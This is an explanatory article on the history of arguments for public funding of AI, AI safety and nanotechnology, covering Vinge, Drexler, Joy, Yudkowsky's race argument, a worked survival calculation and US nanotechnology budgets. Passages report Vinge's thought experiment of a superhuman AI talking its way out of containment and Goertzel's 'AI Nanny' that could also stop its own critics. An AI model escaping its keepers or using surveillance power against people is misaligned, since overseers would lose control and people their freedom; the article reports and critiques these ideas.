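# The case for public funding of AI and AI safety alongside nanotechnology

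## What were governments being asked to fund?

The case for public funding of AI and AI safety alongside nanotechnology is a set of arguments about how governments should spend research money on technologies that could transform or end human life. These arguments emerged in the late 1990s among people who expected both AI and nanotechnology to mature within a few decades. In 2000 the United States announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme that coordinates research on very small structures across agencies. Some advocates responded that AI deserved as much money or should come first, and critics asked where the money would come from. As of late 2026, private companies spend many times more on AI than governments do, and the argument is now largely about safety.

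### Machines more capable than people

These arguments concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, not the AI of the 1990s. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The usual reason for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the condition that the first such machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

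Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its lasting name, the Singularity, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that during this period smarter-than-human minds will drive technological change faster than people can follow, and human forecasts will fail. He thought it could come about through computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

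The forecast depended on the steady growth of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged how it could fail. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cited thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off, and the runaway would never start.

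If the Singularity could happen at all, though, Vinge thought nobody would stop it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned the work would only hand the lead to another. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be contained. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out, and built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals. These are thought experiments, and the one about escape assumes that the machine would try to escape. On these arguments, policy could only influence the conditions under which the Singularity began. Vinge himself asked for little. He wanted computer scientists to take research on networks and interfaces as seriously as AI, and added that he was not proposing that AI be "ignored or less funded".

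The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought a more optimistic version of the idea to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He held that technological progress accelerates and that people will merge with their machines, which may make them nearly immortal. The "singularity technologies" are those that writers in this tradition expected to bring about the Singularity, chiefly AI, nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain interfaces.

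### Two meanings of nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he contrasted "bulk technology", which handles huge numbers of atoms at once, with "molecular technology", which would handle atoms and molecules individually. Flint-chipping, steelmaking and chip manufacture are all bulk technology. As evidence that molecular technology is possible, Drexler pointed to the ribosome, a structure in living cells that reads instructions from a strand of RNA and assembles a matching protein. He expected engineers to learn to design their own proteins, use protein machines to build machines from tougher materials, and then use those to build better machines.

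The proposal, in its mature form, was a factory small enough to sit on a desk. It would take in simple, abundant chemicals, guide reactive molecules into place, and build objects from a data file, much as a 3D printer does. Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems*, proposed production systems that could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and double their own manufacturing equipment in the same time. At that rate, given unlimited raw material, one factory would become more than a billion billion in a week. Most of the hopes and fears about molecular nanotechnology come from this potential for rapid doubling.

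Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean his own proposal. The US government uses the word much more broadly, for the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). This field, nanoscale research, includes carbon nanotubes, powerful microscopes and structures folded out of DNA. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by an American charity evaluator, distinguished these from what Drexler meant because none of them can manufacture large objects by following a program. A government could therefore spend heavily on "nanotechnology" and put almost nothing into Drexler's proposal, molecular nanotechnology.

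It is still unclear whether Drexler's machines can work. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported that it had seen no evidence for them in the peer-reviewed literature. A US National Academy of Sciences review identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but judged that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding experiments to help find out. GiveWell reported that the field still had no accepted proof or refutation in 2015.

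The best-known fear about molecular manufacturing is grey goo, an accident in which self-replicating nanomachines multiply without limit. Drexler raised the possibility in 1986, describing artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce living things to dust within days. He later changed his mind about how much it mattered. In June 2004 he published a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Its main point, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), was that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Factories could still build more factories, so growth would still be exponential, but nothing had to roam loose in the environment. Both men still thought runaway replicators were physically possible if someone designed them on purpose, but they told GiveWell that other dangers were more likely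 and would come sooner. The main danger raised in the overview was weapons that a small group could make cheaply and in bulk.

### How AI and nanotechnology became one debate

Three groups did much of the early arguing. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in the 1980s and has since left, set out to prepare society for molecular nanotechnology and drew up guidelines for developing it responsibly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, in 2000 with two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to speed up AI, but within a few years it had turned to AI's dangers. It called its goal Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI built to be good for humanity. The transhumanists were a looser movement of people who favour using technology to extend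 human abilities and lifespans. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Bill Joy reached more people than any of them. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and, as Karin (2000) noted, had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, so he was hard to dismiss as a crank or an enemy of computers. In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. By robotics he meant intelligent machines, which he thought possible by 2030.

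Joy grouped the three fields because he thought they shared one danger. A robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine could copy itself, while a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, outside the government laboratories that had produced the twentieth century's weapons.

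The three fields have less in common than Joy suggested. Engineered viruses already self-replicate, but by 2004 Drexler was arguing that nanotechnology could do without self-replication. In Good's and Vinge's accounts of AI, the danger comes mainly from a machine's intelligence rather than its ability to copy itself, and one machine might be enough. Training the most capable AI has also turned out to require very large computing facilities as well as knowledge. The three fields did share the prospect of fast, irreversible change with no agency clearly in charge of it, and that was enough for people to keep discussing them together.

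Joy called for "relinquishment" rather than a research budget. He wanted an agreement, enforced by inspections, to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and was encouraged by the US decision to abandon biological weapons. Others with much the same fears advocated research funding instead, usually because they agreed with Vinge that a ban would fail.

Officials grouped a similar set of technologies to Joy's, but for their shared promise rather than their shared danger. In 2002 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, and the Department of Commerce sponsored a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Mihail Roco, a leading figure in the federal nanotechnology programme, edited it with the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. The report argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and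 cognitive science were merging because they increasingly worked on the same small structures, and that the merger could improve human bodies and minds. The four fields became known as NBIC, from their initials. The report recommended making their convergence a national research priority. It grew out of a workshop held in December 2001 and didn't commit anyone to spending money, though readers often took it for a major government initiative.

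### Three requests

People who accepted all of this could still want different things from a government. Some wanted it to pay for the technology, so that the benefits would arrive sooner. In AI that means capability research, which is work meant to make AI systems more powerful. Others wanted it to pay for safety research, which in AI means work meant to make systems do what their makers intend and not cause serious harm. Still others wanted scholars to study the social effects: who loses a job, who gets rich, what the law should permit and how the public gets a say.

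The economic case differs among the three requests. A company can sell a better product, but, as Joy said of the new technologies, "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers." Economists call something a public good when its benefits reach people who did not pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. Knowledge about how to avoid a catastrophe fits that description better than most products do. All three requests also have an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people or attention.

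In practice, funding for safety is hard to separate from funding for capability. Drexler proposed defending against dangerous replicators with a shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Building it would have required mastering molecular nanotechnology first, so funding the defence would have meant funding most of the technology behind the threat. Joy thought the shield might itself attack the living world it was meant to protect. Funding Friendly AI raised the same difficulty, because it meant funding an attempt to build a superintelligence, even if the aim was a safe one.

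All three requests came up in Washington in April 2003, when the House of Representatives' science committee considered a bill to give federal nanotechnology research a legal basis. It invited Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, Foresight's other co-founder and by then its president, to testify alongside an environmental nanotechnology researcher and a political theorist. The committee's briefing paper, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), said Joy had energised the debate, but that many experts thought his predictions belonged in science fiction. The bill would set up a research and development programme across agencies, including research on social and ethical concerns. The most concrete safety concern in the paper was that tiny particles might enter living things and poison them. This is a real hazard of nanoscale materials, and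 "nanotechnology safety" in a budget usually means toxicology of this kind, which has very little to do with grey goo.

The same briefing paper reported that in the 2001 financial year the NSF explicitly invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology, but few researchers applied and the foundation funded none of them. None of its nanotechnology money that year went to its own social science directorate either. The National Academy of Sciences looked into the matter and thought the foundation had acted in good faith, but blamed the way it had set up the competition. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers in a call written mainly for physicists and engineers. Societal study was one of six optional extras, and the review committees had no social scientists on them. By 2003 the foundation required applicants for nanotechnology fabrication centres to include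 a societal component. This history suggests that inviting safety proposals within a larger technology programme may not be enough to get safety research funded.

### Authorised and appropriated money

The bill before the science committee was an authorisation, and many of the figures advocates quote come from such bills. The US Congress normally funds programmes in two steps. An authorising act creates or continues a programme, sets out its purpose, and often names a sum that Congress may provide each year, but it does not usually release the money. An appropriations act, which different committees write, normally every year, then gives agencies the legal power to commit funds.

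The amounts authorised and appropriated can be far apart. If an act authorises $500 million a year for five years, newspapers will report a $2.5 billion programme. But if the appropriations acts then provide only $300 million a year, the agencies will have $1.5 billion to spend, $1 billion less than reported. Appropriations can also exceed authorisations, since Congress often funds programmes whose authorisation has expired. The president's annual budget request is a third figure, which Congress can ignore.

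The National Nanotechnology Initiative spans several agencies and has no single budget. Each agency funds its part from its own appropriation and reports how much of its research it counts as nanotechnology. The published total is the sum of those reports, so it can rise either because agencies are doing more nanotechnology research or because they have relabelled existing work.

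## Why fund AI before or alongside nanotechnology?

More money for nanotechnology was not good news to everyone who hoped for a technological future. Some of them expected molecular nanotechnology to end in a war that nobody would survive, and they wanted superintelligent AI to arrive in time to prevent it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Molecular nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone.
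2. A friendly superintelligence could prevent that catastrophe or defend people against it.
3. Molecular nanotechnology could not protect people from a dangerous superintelligence.
4. So people should try to get superintelligence first.

Nick Bostrom made the argument in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He granted that superintelligence has its own dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them at some point anyway. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and it would speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. He wrote that getting nanotechnology first "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence".

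The evidence for a nanotechnological catastrophe was thin. Bostrom (2009) later wrote that molecular nanotechnology might make weapons that dwarf thermonuclear bombs. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, feared war far more than grey goo. He imagined many organisations racing to develop military uses, then turning to blackmail or attack while insiders tried to seize control. He thought nanoweapons lacked the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons that helped to prevent a nuclear war. But he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and he could not find an account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage or how long each stage would last.

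Bostrom's point about speed applies to weapons as well as defences, because a superintelligence that accelerates nanotechnology brings both forward. People are safer only if the gap between the weapons and the defences arriving shrinks, or if the superintelligence can stop anyone from building the weapons.

### The race to beat nanotechnology

Yudkowsky pressed the argument hardest. In March 1999, before he founded the Singularity Institute, he told the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, that humanity had at most a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. This was his estimate of humanity's overall chance, though people have since retold it as a 70% risk of extinction from nanotechnology alone. He expected "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that could improve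 itself beyond human level, but that his own AI project might finish in 2006 if everything went well.

These figures are known from a reply by a list member who disputed them. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Den Otter (1999) thought Yudkowsky was overrating "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underrating minds beyond human understanding. Den Otter would have accepted almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until humans could upgrade themselves, and suggested moving to Mars in the meantime.

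Yudkowsky (1999) replied that a Mars colony was impractical and that delay made a killing war much more likely. He had already argued that turning a human into a superintelligence would take far better nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world. He therefore saw AI as the remaining option, and thought a superintelligence, unlike "ravenous goo", might turn out to be benevolent. He concluded that people should build a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

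In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated that at the current rate of progress, and without help from the others, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040. AI would therefore come ten years too late. But he thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, so he set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up. He had recently moved his estimate for nanotechnology earlier, partly because of "announced massive investments". If he was right, further investment in nanotechnology would leave less time to build AI.

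He did not ask governments to pay for it. He thought about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, and he hoped to raise this from foundations and later from Silicon Valley millionaires. He wanted "no interference" from politicians. A year later, Yudkowsky (2001) still listed only private foundations and individuals as sources of money for the Singularity Institute's engineers. The race against nanotechnology is a case for public funding only if one also argues that governments should run or finance the race.

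*Introduction to the Singularity*, published by the Institute in October 2000, gave the Institute's best guess that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though this depended heavily on funding. The Institute also believed that its design would be friendly to humanity. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied to a correspondent who had remarked that Yudkowsky's own date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He said the main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by three or four orders of magnitude, because brain cells are slow and the brain therefore needs a huge number of them to do what a fast processor could do in sequence. He added that nanotechnology was moving much faster than he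 had expected.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to test the argument. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it arrives, and nanotechnology has a 30% chance. Suppose also that a friendly superintelligence, if people already have one, cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 3%. Humanity has to survive both arrivals, so the chances multiply:

- If AI comes first, survival is 0.80 × 0.97 = 77.6%.
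- If nanotechnology comes first, survival is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%.

Developing AI first gives a chance of survival more than 21 percentage points higher than developing nanotechnology first. The danger from AI does not affect which order is better, because both calculations include the same 0.80 chance of surviving AI. If AI had a 60% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival would be 38.8% with AI first and 28% with nanotechnology first.

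Yudkowsky (2008) made the same point without numbers in a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. All else being equal, he wanted friendly AI to come before nanotechnology. He thought the right order depended on whether success with one would help with the other, much more than on how dangerous each is on its own. A friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone make AI friendly. Very powerful nanocomputers might make things worse by making AI easier to build.

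All else is unlikely to be equal, though. Moving AI ahead of nanotechnology means hurrying, which leaves less time for safety. If hurrying makes AI riskier, the two 0.80s no longer match. In this example, hurried AI becomes the worse choice once its risk exceeds about 42%, because 0.58 × 0.97 is roughly 56%.

Even a 42% limit is too high if nobody knows which technology would come first without a race. Racing adds AI risk in every case but helps only if nanotechnology would otherwise have come first. If the chance of that is 10%, the chance of survival without a race is 0.10 × 56% plus 0.90 × 77.6%, or 75.4%. Racing then lowers the chance of survival if it raises AI risk from 20% to more than about 22%.

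The table varies the assumptions. In every row AI risk is 20% without a race, and a race always gets AI there first.

| Nanotechnology risk without superintelligence | The same risk with superintelligence | Chance that nanotechnology comes first if nobody races | Survival if nobody races | AI risk above which racing does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 100% | 56.0% | 42% |
| 30% | 3% | 50% | 66.8% | 31% |
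| 30% | 3% | 10% | 75.4% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 100% | 76.0% | 24% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10% | 79.2% | 20.4% |

So the argument for racing holds only if nanotechnology is both very dangerous and very likely to come first. Yudkowsky believed both in 1999, which explains why the odds of a hostile AI mattered so little to him. If the risk from nanotechnology in the top row were 95%, racing would remain worthwhile until AI risk reached about 96%.

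The example assumes that nobody survives any catastrophe, which probably makes the case for AI first look stronger than it is. Yudkowsky himself proposed "survival stations" in space, where some people might live through a nanowar. He also thought that nanotechnology, or even the prospect of it, might trigger a nuclear war that would set civilisation back ten or fifty years without ending it. A hostile superintelligence would be harder to hide from. If some people would survive a nanowar but nobody would survive a hostile AI, then the 56% figure overstates how bad it would be to develop nanotechnology first.

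A government could fund AI safety research without taking a view on whether AI or nanotechnology will arrive first, because the research looks worthwhile either way. Cutting AI risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of survival from 77.6% to 87.3% if AI arrives first, and from 56% to 63% if nanotechnology does.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind about haste

Yudkowsky still preferred that AI come first, but he changed his view of hurrying to build it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he suggested designing a "brute force" AI in advance in case nanotechnology arrived first. This AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by using the powerful computers nanotechnology would provide to search through far more possibilities. He called this the most effective strategy available. By 2008 he saw the same computers as a danger, because they would let people build an AI without understanding it well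 enough to make it friendly.

Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft of his 2008 chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Five years earlier, he had thought he knew how to build an AI himself. The Institute changed course with him, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

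In messages from 1999, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might be hostile, but he did not see this as a reason to slow down because he expected delay to be worse. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later online debate about whether the Institute should ever have tried to build such an AI, therefore slightly overstated the case in writing that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in AI risk in 2000.

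His later proposals gave governments a much larger role. In the *Scientific American* interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined running a government and suggested "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere" for AGI research, with salaries to match the top hedge funds. Although he had once wanted AI as fast as possible, his 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called on governments to halt large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely.

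### An adult or a nanny

Others kept the idea of AI as a protector without Yudkowsky's early deadline. In about 2009, the nanotechnology author J. Storrs Hall responded to opponents of powerful technologies, who liked to compare them to loaded guns in the hands of children. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, he accepted that the comparison had some truth. Nuclear physics could have provided clean energy for everyone, yet it had left countries pointing weapons at each other, and nanotechnology could go the same way. But he argued that AI offered a new option. Instead of giving the children guns, people could "give them … an adult".

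Hall added the condition that people must build the AI right, which is most of the difficulty. An adult who means the children harm is more dangerous than a gun. Hall thought many likely routes led to useful AI that was not a weapon, but the essay did not describe them or estimate their likelihood. In the worked example, he assumed that AI risk is low.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, was less confident. He believed that people did not yet know enough to create friendly AI. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he suggested that humanity might instead build an "AI Nanny" with "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would protect people from dangers such as nanotechnology and delay other AI systems until somebody had solved the safety problems.

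Unlike a simple race to superintelligence, Goertzel's guardian would reduce the risk from later AI as well as from nanotechnology. A mildly superhuman machine might also be easier to correct than a vastly superhuman one. But it would still have to be trustworthy, and somebody would have to decide whom it watched and what it could forbid. An AI powerful enough to stop every dangerous laboratory could also stop its own critics. Any government that paid for it would gain a means of controlling other countries as well as a defence, and those countries would have good reason to object or to build their own.

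### What became of the forecasts

Hall expected AI to come before nanotechnology without a special effort. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, written around the end of 2008, he predicted that AI would begin to improve itself within the next decade and that nanotechnology would follow in the decade after. He used the word "autogenous" for a technology that helps to build its own successor, as an AI that learns new skills or a factory that makes factories might. A chess program or a satellite navigation device did not count, however useful, because it did not help make the next AI.

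| Forecast | AI | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 1999 | 2020; 2006 at the earliest | War before 2015; 2003 at the earliest |
| Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*, 2000 | 2020 at the current rate; target of 2005 to 2010 | Even odds by about 2010 |
| Singularity Institute, October 2000 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | No date |
| Hall, about 2008 | Within about ten years | Within about twenty years |

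As of late 2026, AI has come much closer than nanotechnology to what was forecast for it. General-purpose models can now do a great deal of expert work, while molecular manufacturing is still a proposal. There has been no nanowar, nobody has built Drexler's desktop factory, and nobody built a superintelligence by 2020. Hall was right that AI would come first, but he expected it too early. His date for nanotechnology has not quite passed.

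Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology matters more for the funding argument because he based his deadline on nanotechnology. His evidence that the field had "really taken off" included magazine coverage, the scanning tunnelling microscope, the letters "IBM" spelled in xenon atoms, and experiments that formed chemical bonds by mechanical force. The technical achievements were real, but they showed only that people could move a few atoms with large laboratory instruments, which is far from building a machine that makes weapons in bulk.

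He was also wrong about how AI would be developed. *The Plan to Singularity* rejected the idea that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He expected it to require a large feat of original programming. Companies got much further by applying fairly simple learning methods to huge amounts of data and computing power. His modest budget and his belief that one small group could win the race both depended on AI being developed through original programming.

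Some people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, doubted the whole timetable. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepted that humans might have molecular nanobots and superintelligent AI a century later, but thought both were less likely than enthusiasts supposed. He did not think the prospect excused anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease or climate change. He now looks too cautious about AI, though he has been right about nanobots so far.

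With hindsight, the third and fifth rows of the table of risks are closer to what happened than the first. AI was going to lead anyway, so a reckless race to beat nanotechnology would have added danger and gained very little. Nobody could be sure of that in 1999, but informed opinion already varied widely. People who used one disputed date to justify almost any AI risk should have been worried by their own argument.

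### AI as a tool for making nanotechnology

Molecular machines are very hard to design, and AI could help. This is a separate argument for funding the two fields together, and it does not depend on fear of either. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) predicted, according to a Foresight Institute essay, that automated design systems would make it possible to create nanosystems too complex for human designers. Foresight judged that the prediction had already come true for engineering in general, citing a 1990s program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they had to carry out. But chip designers work with components whose behaviour they know well, while designers of molecular machines often cannot tell what shape a molecule will take or how it will interact with another.

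*Artificial Intelligence for Nanoscale Design*, by Duettmann and Lewis, lists such problems from Foresight workshops, two of which, in 2016 and 2017, were about AI. In one case, software could narrow a couple of million molecules down to about a thousand that might attach to a protein. Perhaps ten or twenty of those would attach well, but the software could not identify them. Chemists also had to combine programs that did not work together, and they lacked reliable databases of molecular structures.

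Goertzel and the chemist Christian Schafmeister proposed a single system to tackle these problems. A person would specify the atoms or molecules to use and what the finished structure had to do. The AI would then generate candidate designs, test them in simulations, keep the best, alter and combine them, and test again. Simulation would avoid the cost of making every candidate in a laboratory. A neural network could also learn to produce results similar to a slow simulator's, but much faster. Goertzel thought AI might be especially good at this because human brains did not evolve to work out how proteins fold. He conceded that building human-level AGI first, and letting it solve everything else, might be "the most rational course". But nobody knew how long that would take, and design tools could be useful in the meantime.

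By 2026 AI could do part of this work. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Other programs propose new proteins for a given purpose. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) describes one that can design proteins to bind to a chosen target, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of its designs did. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures.

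This is progress on the first stage of Drexler's plan, in which engineers learn to design their own proteins. It supports his expectation that computers would take over much of the design work. But the binding tests showed only that the proteins stick to a target, not that they can build things, and did not attempt Drexler's later stages. They also don't answer the National Academy of Sciences' questions about how well his machines would perform. Answering those requires experiments on molecular machinery itself, and better design software would mainly help researchers choose which experiments to try.

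Design tools also complicate the plan to develop AI first as a protector. Yudkowsky and Hall gave AI a single date, as if it would arrive all at once. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people should rethink how superintelligence will emerge, now that many AI systems exist and some outperform humans at particular tasks. If AI arrives piece by piece, software that can design molecular machines may be ready years before anything that could defend people against them. A government that wanted the protector first would have to choose which kinds of AI research to fund, because funding AI in general could speed up molecular nanotechnology too.

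## How did nanotechnology win public money, and where did it go?

The US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in the 2001 financial year. Officials and laboratory scientists who wanted more research in physics, chemistry and engineering won the money, arguing that nanoscale research might one day matter as much as the steam engine or the transistor. Their reasons had little to do with Drexler's desktop factories or fear of a nanowar.

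### How officials made the case

Programme managers at several federal agencies began meeting in 1996 to compare their work on very small structures. One of them, Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation, proposed a national initiative to the White House in 1999. Neal Lane, a physicist who had run the foundation before becoming President Clinton's science adviser, already supported him. Lane had told Congress in 1998 that nanoscale science and engineering was the area most likely to produce "the breakthroughs of tomorrow".

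Lane and Kalil (2005), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, described their part in the campaign. Thomas Kalil was one of Clinton's economic advisers. The two men promised the science agencies that they would fight for the increase if the agencies asked for more nanoscale money than the White House budget office had advised. They lobbied senior White House staff and worked with the budget office on a justification. With help from researchers, they also drew up "grand challenges" that anyone could understand, such as fitting the contents of the Library of Congress into something no bigger than a sugar cube, or finding a tumour while still too small to see.

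Besides the sugar cube example, supporters made a more conventional argument for research funding. Matter often behaves differently at the nanoscale, so discoveries there could lead to new products in many industries. Some of the work might take 20 years or more to produce returns, longer than most companies will wait. Roughly two-thirds of the money would go to university researchers, who would use it to train students. A 1998 assessment had also found that no country yet led the field.

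The initiative also helped with a political problem, which was that federal money for biomedical research had outgrown money for the physical sciences and engineering. Nanotechnology drew on many of the neglected fields at once. Clinton made the initiative the centrepiece of a package that would add nearly $3 billion to research spending, and computing research benefited too. Advocates of an AI programme could have made many of the same promises, but the programme would not have brought in the chemists and materials scientists.

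Clinton announced the initiative in a speech at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. He proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million in one year. Congress provided $422 million, by Lane and Kalil's count. They recalled very little opposition, and even Newt Gingrich, the Republican former Speaker of the House, supported the plan. The main exception they mentioned was Joy's *Wired* essay, which came out after Clinton's speech. Most scientists, they wrote, rejected Joy's specific scenarios, though they agreed with him that small groups were gaining more power to destroy.

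Drexler's own pitch resembled the official one. In an open letter to the president, published on the website Edge, he promised computers a billion times more powerful, aircraft and spacecraft with 98% less structural mass, and medical tools that could repair cells. He called these technologies "economically and strategically decisive" and did not mention grey goo or extinction. Both sides also traced their ideas to the physicist Richard Feynman, who suggested in a 1959 lecture that people might one day arrange individual atoms as they liked. But Drexler's benefits all depended on one invention that nobody had made, while the officials could point to dozens of laboratories already making nanotubes, tiny crystals and thin wires. If one of those lines of research failed, the others could still produce something useful.

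### What Congress authorised and what agencies spent

Congress gave the programme a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December 2003. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). It is unclear from the vote which arguments persuaded members, but the law's aims, set out in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), include global leadership, industrial competitiveness and faster commercial use, much as Lane and Kalil had argued.

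The Act authorised $3.679 billion for five agencies over the financial years 2005 to 2008. The agencies' later reports show how much they spent.

| Agency | Authorised, 2005–2008 ($ million) | Reported spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 1,734 | 1,492 |
| Department of Energy | 1,459 | 920 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 307 | 330 |
| NASA | 154 | 132 |
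| Environmental Protection Agency | 25 | 31 |
| Total | 3,679 | 2,905 |

The five agencies spent $774 million less than the Act authorised, and the Department of Energy accounted for about 70% of the gap. Yet the National Nanotechnology Initiative spent $5.5 billion in total in those years, because the Act left out the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health, which spent about $2.6 billion between them. The authorised sum was therefore about a quarter more than the five agencies spent, and a third less than the whole initiative spent.

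Lane and Kalil, who wanted more money for the field, complained in 2005 that the Act's main practical effect so far had been more reviews and reports. The authorised sums ran out after 2008. The House voted 407 to 6 that year to renew the law, but the Senate did not act, and later attempts also failed. Spending kept rising anyway and reached $1.9 billion in 2010. The yearly appropriations mattered far more than the authorising Act, which is a warning for anyone who wants a similar law for AI.

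### Drexler, Smalley and the missing machines

The Act did not rule out molecular nanotechnology. Its definition of nanotechnology covers the ability to "manipulate, and manufacture at the atomic, molecular, and supramolecular levels", which would include a Drexler factory. But agencies met that definition by funding research they already knew how to judge.

Drexler complained about this in his letter. He thought interest in fashionable subjects such as biotechnology, materials and microelectronics had "diverted resources into short-term efforts that are well worth doing", at the expense of the molecular machines his factories needed. He asked the president to make those machines a central priority of the initiative. He also argued that policymakers did not have to defer to narrow technical experts, because all manufacturing depends on machines with moving parts. That was a weak reason to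 overrule the experts. Chemists already make drugs and plastics by the tonne without machines that grip individual molecules, and a general point about factories does not show whether a molecular one would work.

The best-known of those experts was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms. He had urged Congress to fund the initiative. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that Drexler's "assemblers", machines that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules one at a time, could never work. His objection had two parts:

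- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, and controlling it would require a manipulator for each of them. The manipulators are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom would often bond to the manipulator holding it, and the machine could not let go.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His machines would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against the right spot, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed again to the ribosome, which builds proteins without fingers.

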